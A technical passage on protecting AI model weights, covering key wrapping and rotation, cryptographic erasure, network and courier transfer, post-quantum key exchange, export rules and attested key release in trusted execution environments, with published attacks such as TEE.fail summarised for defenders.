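To rotate a model key, or replace it with a new one, the HSM unwraps each data key with the old model key and wraps it with the new one, without releasing any unwrapped key. For 500 checkpoints, the HSM produces only 20 KB of new wrapped keys.

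Replacing the data keys is much more work because a server has to decrypt and re-encrypt every file. At the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, the cryptography takes about 11 minutes for a 2 TB checkpoint, or nearly four days for 500 of them on one machine, not counting the time to read and write a petabyte. Barker and Barker say the cost of changing keys is sometimes "painfully high", as when re-encrypting very large databases. In such cases, they say, the stronger security needed for a longer cryptoperiod may be justified.

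After a leak, the right response depends on what the attacker already has:

| What the attacker has | Does rewrapping help? | Does re-encrypting help? |
|---|---|---|
| The old model key only | Yes, if the old wrapped data keys are gone | Yes, but it is more work than necessary |
| The old model key and a wrapped data key | No | Yes, if the old encrypted files are gone |
| Both of these and the encrypted checkpoint | No | No |

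Old backups can undo either remedy, since they may contain the old wrapped keys and the old files. Frequent rotation isn't always safer, because, as Barker and Barker warn, each change is another chance for a mistake when people distribute keys by hand. A developer could reasonably let the HSM rotate model keys automatically every year and hold a new ceremony for the root key much less often.

### Cryptographic erasure

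Cryptographic erasure works even on forgotten encrypted copies. The current rules are in the second revision of SP 800-88 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which NIST published in September 2025. Its July draft, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST, 2025), notes that the method typically takes a fraction of a second. The method may also be the only practical way to sanitize cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical drives.

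As under MP-6, every copy of the key must be destroyed, and the device must never have held the data unencrypted. The draft also warns against relying on this method when backup or escrow copies of the key exist, unless the organization is confident about how they were stored and managed. NIST (2025) says the final version covers more types of keys, adds guidance on erasing them, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. The last change matters for model weights because their wrapping keys are usually kept in a separate HSM.

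The key hierarchy determines how selectively an organization can erase model weights. Destroying a model key erases all of that model's checkpoints. To erase only version 42, the organization has to find and destroy every wrapped copy of that version's data key, including those in backups, or rewrap the data keys it wants to keep under a new model key and then destroy the old one. An erased model can still be recovered if the 3-of-5 recovery shares can restore the root key and a backup still holds the model key wrapped under it.

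Decrypted weights in a server's temporary files, an engineer's test copy or a thief's copy remain readable after cryptographic erasure. If a server kept the data key after loading the model, that key can also still decrypt any remaining encrypted copy of the file.

### Stolen service identities

The main weakness of an HSM is that it carries out any request made with a valid credential, even a stolen one. An intruder who steals a server's credential can download the encrypted checkpoint, ask the HSM to unwrap the data key, and decrypt the file on another machine. The HSM has worked correctly, and the request looks ordinary in its log. Barker and Barker make the general point that subverting a system can take less time and money than attacking its cryptography.

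Security engineers have several replies, and each helps with part of the problem.

**Rate limits.** An HSM or key service can limit how many keys it unwraps per hour. This would slow down someone trying to steal all of a company's models, but it does little to protect a single model, since one request may be enough. If 500 servers each load a model once a day, a limit on the total has to allow 500 requests, and one more is hard to notice. A limit for each server works better, because a second request from a server that hasn't restarted is suspicious.

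It is more practical to approve a deployment as a whole, for example version 42 on a named group of servers until 6 p.m., than to require two people to approve every request to load the weights. That would stop many thefts, but with 500 loads a day the approvers would soon approve requests without reading them. If deployments are approved as a whole, people would approve individual requests only in unusual cases, such as when an engineer wants the weights on a research machine.

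An access policy can limit each server's identity to one model key, one network and one operation. A stolen credential then can't open other models or work from the attacker's own computer. But an intruder who has taken over the server still meets all these conditions. A stricter policy releases the key only after the server proves what software it is running.

If one administrator can edit the access policy, that person can add a new server to the list and avoid the other checks. Policy changes therefore need M-of-N approval at least as much as the keys do.

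Even with these gaps, the intruder has to make a request, which leaves a record the company may notice. The company can also revoke the stolen identity's access, and the wrapping key that protects its other models is still safe.

### Government guidance and developers' disclosures

NSA wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organizations to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". For archived releases, it recommends keeping the keys in a secure vault or HSM, separate from the encrypted model. It also recommends limiting access to weights to privileged users under two-person control.

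The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that run models someone else developed, on their own premises or in private clouds. It suggests, among other things, isolating weight storage by "using an HSM". For a sizable model, this makes sense only if the HSM holds the keys and ordinary storage holds the weights.

AI developers have disclosed less about their keys than about who may see the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts unreleased weights at rest and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. Its list of security measures doesn't identify who holds the keys. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI keeps credentials and other secrets in key management services. Those secrets may or may not include the keys for its weights.

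Anthropic gave more detail about approvals in its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections. An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. The security key is a login device, unrelated to the keys that encrypt the weights. Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval of access for model deployments. The report's security chapter mentions encryption only in general terms and doesn't describe HSMs or the custody of wrapping keys.

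Both companies can reasonably leave out details that would help an attacker. But a developer could say whether its cloud providers can unwrap its data keys, and how many people it takes to restore a root key, without revealing where the HSMs are or who holds the key shares.

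## Moving weights over networks and on removable drives

Encrypting a weight file before sending it protects the file until the receiving server decrypts it. The weights then often cross the cluster's own network unencrypted. Encrypting the network traffic can protect them there, and it also adds a second layer of encryption between sites, where other companies may own the cable.

### From storage to the cluster

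Suppose a 2 TB file in one data center has to reach a cluster in the same building and another cluster at a second site.

| Hop | Usual network encryption | If the file itself is encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to the server that loads the model | TLS | Still protected |
| Loading server to other servers in the cluster | Often none | Already decrypted |
| Storage to the edge of the site | TLS, sometimes MACsec | Still protected |
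| First site to second site | IPsec, MACsec or an inline encryptor | Still protected |
| Edge of the second site to its storage | TLS | Still protected |

TLS encrypts a connection between two programs. Many storage services put a load balancer in front of their servers, and the load balancer may end the TLS connection and forward the data to the servers unencrypted. A developer that relies on TLS alone needs to know where each connection ends.

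MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between two neighboring devices, such as a server and its switch. Circuits in the network port handle the encryption, so it is fast and programs need no changes. Each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next link, so an intruder who controls a switch can read everything passing through it. IPsec avoids this because its two ends can be many hops apart, and the devices between them receive only ciphertext and addresses.

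The rule against repeating an AES-GCM nonce also applies to networks. MACsec builds each nonce from a packet counter, which originally had 32 bits. A 400-gigabit-per-second link full of 1,500-byte packets uses up that counter in a little over two minutes, and the devices then need a new key. A later version has a 64-bit counter, which would last about 18,000 years at the same rate.

The most common gap is the high-speed fabric that joins the servers in a cluster. These networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one server's network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving its processor. Software encryption would undo much of that advantage because it uses the processor. Zhu and colleagues measured AES-GCM at about 45 gigabits per second, so one 400-gigabit port would need about nine such streams. Some newer network cards encrypt Ethernet traffic in hardware.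 InfiniBand, the main alternative to Ethernet in these clusters, includes "keys" in its packets, but these control access and don't encrypt data.

To save time, one server may load the weights and broadcast them over this fabric to hundreds of others. In reinforcement learning, the training servers also keep sending updated weights to the servers that generate the model's practice answers. Someone who tapped the right cables or took over a switch could collect the weights without accessing the storage system or the HSM.

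SC-8 accepts physical protection in place of encryption, which is reasonable for short cables in a locked room that the developer controls. Physical protection is weaker in a rented building where the landlord's technicians service the switches. The developer can reduce the exposure by having each server fetch and decrypt its own part of the file, but this does not protect the traffic that training creates.

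### The link to a second site

A private line between two data centers can be tapped. In October 2013, The Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had tapped the links between Google's data centers and those between Yahoo's. Google already encrypted connections from its users, but not all the traffic between its data centers, and it sped up a project to encrypt those links too.

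Developers usually encrypt traffic between sites with IPsec or MACsec on routers, or with an inline network encryptor, a separate device that encrypts everything leaving the site. A router runs a lot of software unrelated to encryption, and a flaw in any of it might expose the traffic or the keys. An inline encryptor does one job and is easier to test. It can also be set to fail closed, so traffic stops if it breaks instead of going out unencrypted.

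This kind of network encryption protects data only while it travels between the two sites. The encryptor at the second site decrypts the traffic before passing it to the network behind it, so anyone with access to that network could copy the weight file unless the file itself was encrypted before it was sent.

### How the two ends agree on a key

Both ends of a connection need the same AES key, and they can't simply send it over a line that someone may be tapping. TLS and IPsec solve this with Diffie–Hellman key agreement. A toy version uses the public number 2 and does all its arithmetic modulo 101:

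1. The storage server picks a secret number, 7, and sends 2^7 mod 101 = 27.
2. The loading server picks 11 and sends 2^11 mod 101 = 28.
3. The storage server computes 28^7 mod 101 = 61.
4. The loading server computes 27^11 mod 101 = 61.

Both now have 61, and neither sent it. An eavesdropper has seen 27 and 28 and would need to find one of the exponents. That takes a few tries with numbers this small. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, and there is no known practical way to find the exponent with an ordinary computer.

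An attacker who can change the traffic can also agree on one key with each server and pass messages between them. To prevent this, each server signs its part of the exchange and the other checks the signature against a certificate. In many TLS connections only one side signs, which is not enough to control who can download weights. The servers then derive their AES keys from the shared number and erase the exponents. Someone who steals a server's signing key a year later can't use it to decrypt the old sessions.

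MACsec can avoid public-key cryptography. An administrator installs the same secret key on both devices, which use it to encrypt new session keys. This works well for a few links but is hard to manage for thousands.

### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could find the exponents in a Diffie–Hellman exchange and break RSA encryption. Nobody has publicly shown one that can do this at real key sizes. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait to decrypt it until such a computer exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Erasing the exponents doesn't prevent this, because the computer could recover them from the two public values in the recording.

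The best general quantum attack on AES-256 would still need about 2^128 steps to find a key, which is far from feasible. The quantum threat is therefore mainly to the messages used to deliver or agree on keys.

Even if the developer encrypted the file in advance, the key delivery needs quantum-resistant encryption at least as much as the bulk transfer does. Suppose the HSM encrypts the data key with a server's RSA public key and sends it to that server. An attacker who records that message, which is only a few hundred bytes long, and also has the 2 TB of ciphertext can wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt the message, then use the key to open the file.

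Weights are probably less exposed to this threat than diplomatic cables, because they lose value faster. A model recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2036 would have little commercial value if progress continues at anything like its recent pace. It could still matter if the model had dangerous abilities that its developer never released, or if it had memorized sensitive training data. An attacker who can already tap the line has little reason not to record the encrypted weights, since 2 TB fits on one cheap drive.

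NIST's main answer is ML-KEM, which it published as FIPS 203 in August 2024. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, a way for one side to send the other a fresh 32-byte secret. The receiver publishes a matrix A and a vector

t = As + e

where s is secret and e is a set of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find s by ordinary linear algebra. With them, no efficient method is publicly known for either kind of computer. The sender uses A and t to disguise the 32-byte secret, and the receiver uses s to recover it, rounding away the errors.

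ML-KEM-768, the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes, uses two messages that carry 1,184 and 1,088 bytes of key material, compared with 32 bytes each for the elliptic-curve method X25519. The difference is negligible for a 2 TB transfer.

Because ML-KEM is much newer than Diffie–Hellman, many systems use both and derive the session key from the two results, so an attacker has to break both methods. Major web browsers already do this in TLS. A draft NIST plan from November 2024 would disallow the older public-key methods after 2035. NSA has moved faster for national security systems. It requires ML-KEM-1024, the largest size, and most new purchases must comply from January 1, 2027.

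Validated modules have been slower to add ML-KEM. OpenSSL added it in version 3.5, released in April 2025, so its validated module, version 3.1.2, doesn't have it. Amazon announced in December 2024 that a version of its AWS-LC library with ML-KEM had entered the CMVP's queue. A vendor may advertise ML-KEM long before the product's certificate lists it, so a buyer has to check the certificate.

An agency may be able to use a validated module and still protect against quantum computers. NIST's rules for deriving keys let a system combine a secret from an approved method with one from another source. The agency can rely on validated elliptic-curve key agreement for compliance and mix in a secret from an ML-KEM implementation that has no certificate yet. If the ML-KEM code is faulty, the connection should be about as secure as with elliptic-curve key agreement alone, provided the fault doesn't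 leak other keys.

### Two encryptors in series

The SL5 Standard has stricter rules for networks than SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues describe a private network that has no connection to the outside world and may span several sites. This network contains the weight enclaves described earlier.

Every link between sites must pass through at least two inline encryptors, each from a different manufacturer and validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Outgoing traffic goes through encryptor A and then encryptor B. At the other end, a second B removes the outer layer of encryption and a second A removes the inner one. An attacker who finds a flaw in B gets only data that is still encrypted by A.

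The idea comes from NSA's "Rule of Two", part of a program that lets agencies protect classified information with layers of commercial products. It works as long as the two devices fail independently. Thiergart and colleagues define "different suppliers" as different companies, but two companies can buy the same chip or build on the same open-source library. One administrator with the passwords to both devices would also be a shared point of failure. An organization that follows the rule should ask each supplier what components its encryptor uses and give the two devices separate administrators and keys.

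The Level 3 requirement limits the choice of products. For example, Rajant, a maker of wireless networks, advertises an inline encryptor for defense and government customers, but its FIPS 140-3 certification is Level 2, so it would not qualify. Using two devices also makes outages more likely. If each device is available 99.9% of the time and fails closed, a link with both devices at each end is available about 99.6% of the time, or down for roughly 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such encryptors as an open question.

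They also leave open whether to prefer Type 1 encryptors. A private company can buy commercial devices, and NSA accepts two layers of them for some classified traffic. However, NSA's program also has its own list of approved products and its own configuration rules, so using two devices with Level 3 certificates is not equivalent. NSA examines Type 1 devices much more closely, and it designs systems to withstand the same kind of state attacker. A developer that obtained a Type 1 device through the government would have to accept government rules on handling the device and its keys.

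Traffic from the weight enclaves must be encrypted, and any cable that carries it outside the secure area must also be in a protected distribution system, which uses measures such as sealed conduit and alarms to make tapping difficult. The usual rules for classified facilities require such a system only for unencrypted traffic.

### Bandwidth limits and training across sites

Even with two encryptors, the standard does not allow weight enclaves at different sites to connect directly. Each enclave stays in one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted physical media.

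Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit to each organization, but the arithmetic is simple. For a theft of 2 TB to take a year, the limit would be

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes per token, that is enough for roughly 16,000 tokens of output a second, so the model could still answer many questions. A thief could shorten the year to three months by compressing each parameter from two bytes to half a byte, with some loss of quality. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic through all the enclave's exits, or the thief could use several at once.

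The rule makes it very hard to train one model at two sites. At every step of ordinary training, servers exchange gradients, which are the numbers used to adjust each parameter. A full set of gradients is as large as the weights at the same precision, so a single exchange would take a year under the limit above.

Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of reinforcement learning in which couriers carry gradients between the sites once a day. A courier who delivers 2 TB a day provides an average of 185 megabits per second, which is 365 times the limit in the example. But if a training step takes 10 seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023 for training over slow connections, typically synchronizes every 500 steps. Daily exchanges would need a method that tolerates much longer gaps, or they would waste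 much of the computing power.

A daily courier also weakens the bandwidth limit's protection. A drive that can hold the gradients can also hold the weights, and the two are hard to tell apart once encrypted. Someone inside the enclave would have to check what goes onto each drive before it leaves.

The rule rests on a judgment that long-distance connections may not be safe against a state attacker even with several validated encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether this is right. If the encryptors can be trusted, the rule is a heavy burden that adds little protection against attackers outside the connection. But encryptors can't stop an intruder inside the enclave from sending the weights out through the link. Only the bandwidth limit would slow that down, so an organization that became confident in its encryptors would still have a reason to keep the limit.

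### Sending a drive by courier

A courier can also be faster than a network for very large amounts of data. A case of fifty 8 TB drives delivered in 12 hours averages 74 gigabits per second, not counting the time to fill and read the drives.

SP 800-53 leaves most details of such a delivery to the organization. For one drive with a 2 TB checkpoint, a procedure that satisfies the media controls and SC-28(1) might look like this:

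1. **Authorization.** Two people approve the trip in writing. The approval names the model version, the drive's serial number, the couriers and the destination.
2. **Encryption.** A server in a controlled area encrypts the checkpoint under a new data key, made only for this trip, and writes the ciphertext to an empty drive. It also signs a list of hashes of the encrypted chunks. The readable weights never touch the drive.
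3. **Labeling.** Staff mark the drive with its handling rules and an inventory number, as the control on media marking (MP-3) requires. The outer package carries only an address and a number, so it doesn't advertise its contents.
4. **Courier.** Staff seal the drive in a numbered, tamper-evident bag inside a locked case. Two couriers travel with it and record every handover.
5. **Receipt.** The receiving staff check the seal and serial number, then connect the drive to an isolated machine and check the signed hashes. This works without the data key and reveals whether anyone has changed the file.
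6. **Key delivery.** When the sending site has confirmation of receipt, it encrypts the data key for the receiving site's HSM and sends it over a network.
7. **Erasure.** The receiving site re-encrypts the checkpoint under a data key of its own. Both sites destroy the key made for the trip, and staff then sanitize or shred the drive.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters. If the drive disappears on the way, the sender destroys the key and loses only the drive and some time. If the sender had sent the key ahead of the drive, they would also have to worry about who at the destination could have copied it. If the couriers carried the key too, little more than the lock on the case would protect the weights.

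The couriers could still copy the ciphertext or let someone else copy it. If whoever has the copy also records the key delivery in step 6, the quantum risk applies here too, and ML-KEM is worth using for that one small message. The quantum risk doesn't arise if the HSMs at the two sites already share a symmetric wrapping key.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced a plan to run OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, is the best public account of how the weights got there. It reports that OpenAI staff and armed guards arrived in May 2025 with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the reasoning model o3.

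Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox reports that the move took place in August, after scientists had used the model for a wide range of other research. Either way, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI could not have sent the weights over an ordinary network link.

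The briefcases and guards are consistent with the physical protections in MP-5. Vox doesn't mention encryption, the number of drives, who held any keys or what happened to the drives afterward. Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, and doesn't say who described the delivery to him. OpenAI promises encryption at rest in its security framework, so it would be surprising if it had sent the weights unencrypted, but the public record doesn't show whether they were encrypted.

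The delivery also put a copy of the weights under another organization's control. That copy's safety now depends mostly on how the laboratory runs Venado.

### The certified USB drives of 2010

A courier procedure could use a self-encrypting drive with a FIPS certificate. In January 2010, Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim had to warn customers about USB drives with AES-256 hardware encryption, several of which had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates.

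The German security company SySS had studied how the drives unlocked. The owner typed a password into a program on a Windows computer, which checked it and, if it was right, sent the drive an unlocking message. SySS found that this message was the same for every password and every drive of that type. It wrote a small tool that made the program send the message after any password. The drive then decrypted its contents as usual.

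Kingston recalled the affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates. NIST said its initial analysis suggested that the flaw was in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified. That probably describes the module's boundary accurately, but a thief could still read the files on a lost drive in seconds, even though AES worked and the certificate was genuine.

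The Radboud researchers found the same basic mistake in other drives nearly nine years later. Model weights are therefore safer if the sender encrypts the file before copying it to the drive, with a data key that the drive never receives. A certified drive is still useful as a second layer, but a buyer who wants to depend on it should ask whether the password check happens inside the certified boundary and whether the drive needs the password to compute its key.

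### When an encrypted transfer counts as an export

Sending controlled technology abroad normally counts as an export and may need a license. US rules make an exception for data with suitable encryption. The Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls sets it out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

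- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption uses modules "compliant with" FIPS 140-2 or its successors, along with key management that follows NIST's guidance, or other means that are at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

The third condition is looser than the rule for federal agencies. It requires compliance rather than validation and allows equally effective alternatives, so a sound library without a certificate could qualify. FIPS 140-3 counts because it is a successor to FIPS 140-2. The condition also refers to key management, so a developer that kept the data key in a file beside the encrypted weights would have trouble showing that it followed NIST's guidance.

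End-to-end encryption here means that the data stays encrypted from the sender, or the edge of the sender's secure network in the sender's country, to the recipient, or the equivalent edge of the recipient's network. A pair of inline encryptors at two sites can meet this condition, but a TLS connection that a cloud company decrypts and re-encrypts in a third country would not. The sender must also not give any third party the means to decrypt the data, which could be a problem for a developer that keeps its keys in a cloud provider's key service.

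The exception includes the word "taking," so it also covers a courier carrying an encrypted drive. Under the rule, data crossing the internet does not count as stored in the countries it passes through. The rule has no similar provision for a drive in a hotel safe, so couriers should avoid stopovers in embargoed countries.

The exception covers the encrypted data and doesn't give the recipient permission to read it. Under § 734.19, someone who hands over a key or password, knowing that this will release controlled technology without a required license, needs the same authorization as for the technology itself. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology, have a similar exception. Its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, also refers to FIPS 140-2 "or its successors".

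For most AI developers, the exception currently matters less than it might have, because the United States no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights. The Commerce Department created one in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, the rule required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models and set May 15, 2025 as the compliance date for most of its provisions. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it did not cover models with openly available weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if those closed models exceeded the rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations.

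The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts exports of advanced chips and their use by companies based in China and other embargoed countries. The repeal removes 4E091, the export classification for model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

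Other restrictions can still apply. Sanctions cover certain countries and buyers, and a model built for a weapons program might fall under the arms regulations. The November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains § 734.18, so a developer relying on the exception should check the current wording. Encrypting the weights to this standard is still sensible because it protects them from theft and a future administration could reinstate the control.

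## Releasing keys only to machines that prove their state

An HSM that checks only a server's credential will release a data key to anyone who has stolen the credential. Attested key release also requires the server to first send signed evidence, produced by its own chips, of what hardware it has and what software it has started. This matters most when the weights run on someone else's hardware, such as a cloud company's or a customer's. The evidence is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it, and in 2025 researchers extracted such a key with equipment costing less than $1,000.

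### How a machine proves what it is running

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can read everything in memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory and blocks software outside the TEE, including the server's operating system and hypervisor, from reading it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a TEE.

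The owner of the weights can't see whether a remote server has turned these protections on. Attestation lets the owner check, and it has four parts.

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A valid signature made with the private key shows that the signature came from a genuine H100.

**Measured boot.** As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a register:

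new value = H(old value ‖ hash of next component)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't remove the record of its own loading. Changing one byte of any component changes the final value. Secure boot separately stops unsigned software from running. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes GPUs that use both.

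The chip signs a report containing the measurements and details such as its firmware version. The report should also include a random number chosen by the requester, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

The **verifier** checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked them, and compares the measurements with approved reference values. NVIDIA runs an online service for this and supports local checks at sites with no internet connection, but it warns that local revocation data may be out of date.

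A matching hash shows only that the machine started a particular program, so someone has to check that the program is safe before adding its hash to the list. The verifier also has to check the chip's mode, because the H100 has a developer mode that turns its performance counters back on, which could reveal what a program is doing. Only the host can switch modes (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*), and the host is the part of the machine that the weights' owner doesn't trust.

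### A key release, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run version 42 of its model on a rented server with one GPU. The encrypted checkpoint is already on the server's drive.

| Step | Where the cryptography happens | Could it be a validated module? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU measures it and encrypts its memory | The CPU's security firmware and memory encryption engine | In principle, but NIST approved AES-XTS, which Intel uses here, for storage devices |
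| 2. The virtual machine creates a key pair for this release only | A software library in the virtual machine | Yes, though the certificate may not cover the source of the random seed |
| 3. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine that includes the new public key or its hash | The CPU's security processor or, on Intel, a special enclave | Only if the chipmaker submits that component for testing |
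| 4. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and mode | The GPU's root of trust, which holds the fused key | Only if NVIDIA submits it |
| 5. The key service checks both reports against its policy | The key service's software | Yes for checking signatures, but the laboratory doesn't test the policy |
| 6. The key service unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the new public key | An HSM | Yes, at Level 3 |
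| 7. The virtual machine recovers the data key and decrypts the checkpoint | The software library | Yes |
| 8. The driver encrypts the weights again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them | The driver and the GPU's AES-GCM engine | Each end would need its own validation |

An agency could therefore use validated modules for everything that touches the data key in steps 6 and 7. Doing the same for the chips in between is harder, because a buyer can't replace the part of a processor that signs reports.

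The public key in step 3 ties the release to one virtual machine, because only the machine with the matching private key can decrypt the reply. Without the public key, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an uncompromised server and have the data key sent elsewhere.

The GPU's report needs a similar link to the virtual machine, because a genuine report from a GPU in another building would also have a valid signature. In NVIDIA's design, the driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and checks the GPU's identity before using it. The key service relies on the virtual machine to do this correctly, and the CPU's report is the evidence that the virtual machine will.

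Step 8 is needed because the CPU blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory. The driver places encrypted data in a shared area, the bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it from there. NVIDIA measured a transfer rate of roughly 4 GB/s on early H100 systems, so a 140 GB model would take about 35 seconds to load. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection directly if the CPU also supports the feature, which avoids the extra copying.

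### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

The procedure above largely follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which gives a reference design for running a model on a provider's hardware without letting the provider read the weights. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The paper describes a proposal, not a service that Anthropic operates, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents the work as a step toward future deployments. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch systems of this general kind by mid-2027.

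The program inside the TEE is a loader that fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model. It contains no secrets, so the developer and the provider can both read its source code. They also need to know that the running program came from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets an identical file, whose hash becomes the reference value.

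The design leaves open where the key service should run:

| Location | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | Often has built-in support for checking reports | An attacker with the developer's administrator account, or the provider itself, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer owns | The provider can't edit the policy | The developer has to write the checks on reports, where mistakes are easy to make |
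| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Some TEEs have no lasting storage for a key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 as requiring the last of these, because RAND wants the key generated and stored within the TEE. This requirement is hard to combine with keeping a wrapping key in an HSM and recovery shares in several safes. A developer that keeps its only key in a TEE's memory could lose the ability to decrypt the weights in a power cut.

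Old software is another risk. Suppose the developer releases a loader that fixes a flaw, but the old loader's hash stays on the approved list. An attacker can start the old loader, wait for it to receive the data key, and exploit the flaw. The key service releases the key because the old loader's report is accurate and its hash is still approved. To prevent this, the old hash has to be deleted from the list as soon as the new loader is running.

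### Gemini on hardware that Google doesn't control

Google already sells something close to this with Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its product for customers' own data centers. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions, an air-gapped one on hardware that Google supplies and a connected one on hardware that the customer owns.

Weights are harder to protect in the connected version. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys, installs and maintains the machine, while Google supplies and manages the software. Google Cloud specifies a Dell server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors, eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and FIPS-certified drives. A Google technician visits to install the software, and the model then runs in confidential virtual machines.

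The machine has to keep proving its state to Google over the internet, using Intel's SGX attestation service. If the connection stays down for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This lets Google stop a machine that a customer has disconnected, although a thief may need less than 30 minutes. Google Cloud's description doesn't cover how the machine gets the key to the weights, so it isn't clear how closely the product matches the key release in the table.

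An air-gapped machine can't send regular reports to Google. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, wrote that the air-gapped product had authorization for US Secret and Top Secret missions, so its buyers include organizations with guarded buildings. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the air-gapped product ran both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Pro, but the documentation for the connected version lists only Flash. Google may be more cautious about customers' own hardware, or the larger model may not suit a single server.

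Most of the vendors' promises concern customers' data. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted and hidden from the infrastructure's operators. Cohere's *Security Model* makes a similar promise about prompts and responses for its own encrypted service. The same isolation should also hide weights from the host, but that would be a separate promise to a different party.

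Cirrascale, a reseller that offers Gemini on a disconnected Dell appliance with eight GPUs, makes the bolder claims about weights. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the model as able to "vanish when you pull the plug". The company's chief executive, Driggers, told a reporter that the model exists only in memory and that the machine turns itself off if it detects an intrusion (interview on longform.social). That should stop someone who opens a running machine. It would do less against an owner who altered the machine before the model arrived, unless the detection also works with the power off.

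### TEE.fail and the other attacks on memory

Three physical attacks published in 2025 targeted the connection between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October, extended the approach to DDR5, the type in current servers.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, placed a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

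Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, the mode used to encrypt drives, with the memory address in place of the sector number. The same data at the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Without breaking AES, someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can recognize repeated values and, in some programs, work out a secret from them. This weakness matters little on a stolen drive because the thief usually sees only one version of each sector, while someone watching memory sees many versions as the data changes.

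Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided the problem by changing the tweak at every write, but it could protect at most 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped that design on servers to protect up to 1 TB. Large models need the larger capacity, so the choice that introduced the weakness also made TEEs useful for AI.

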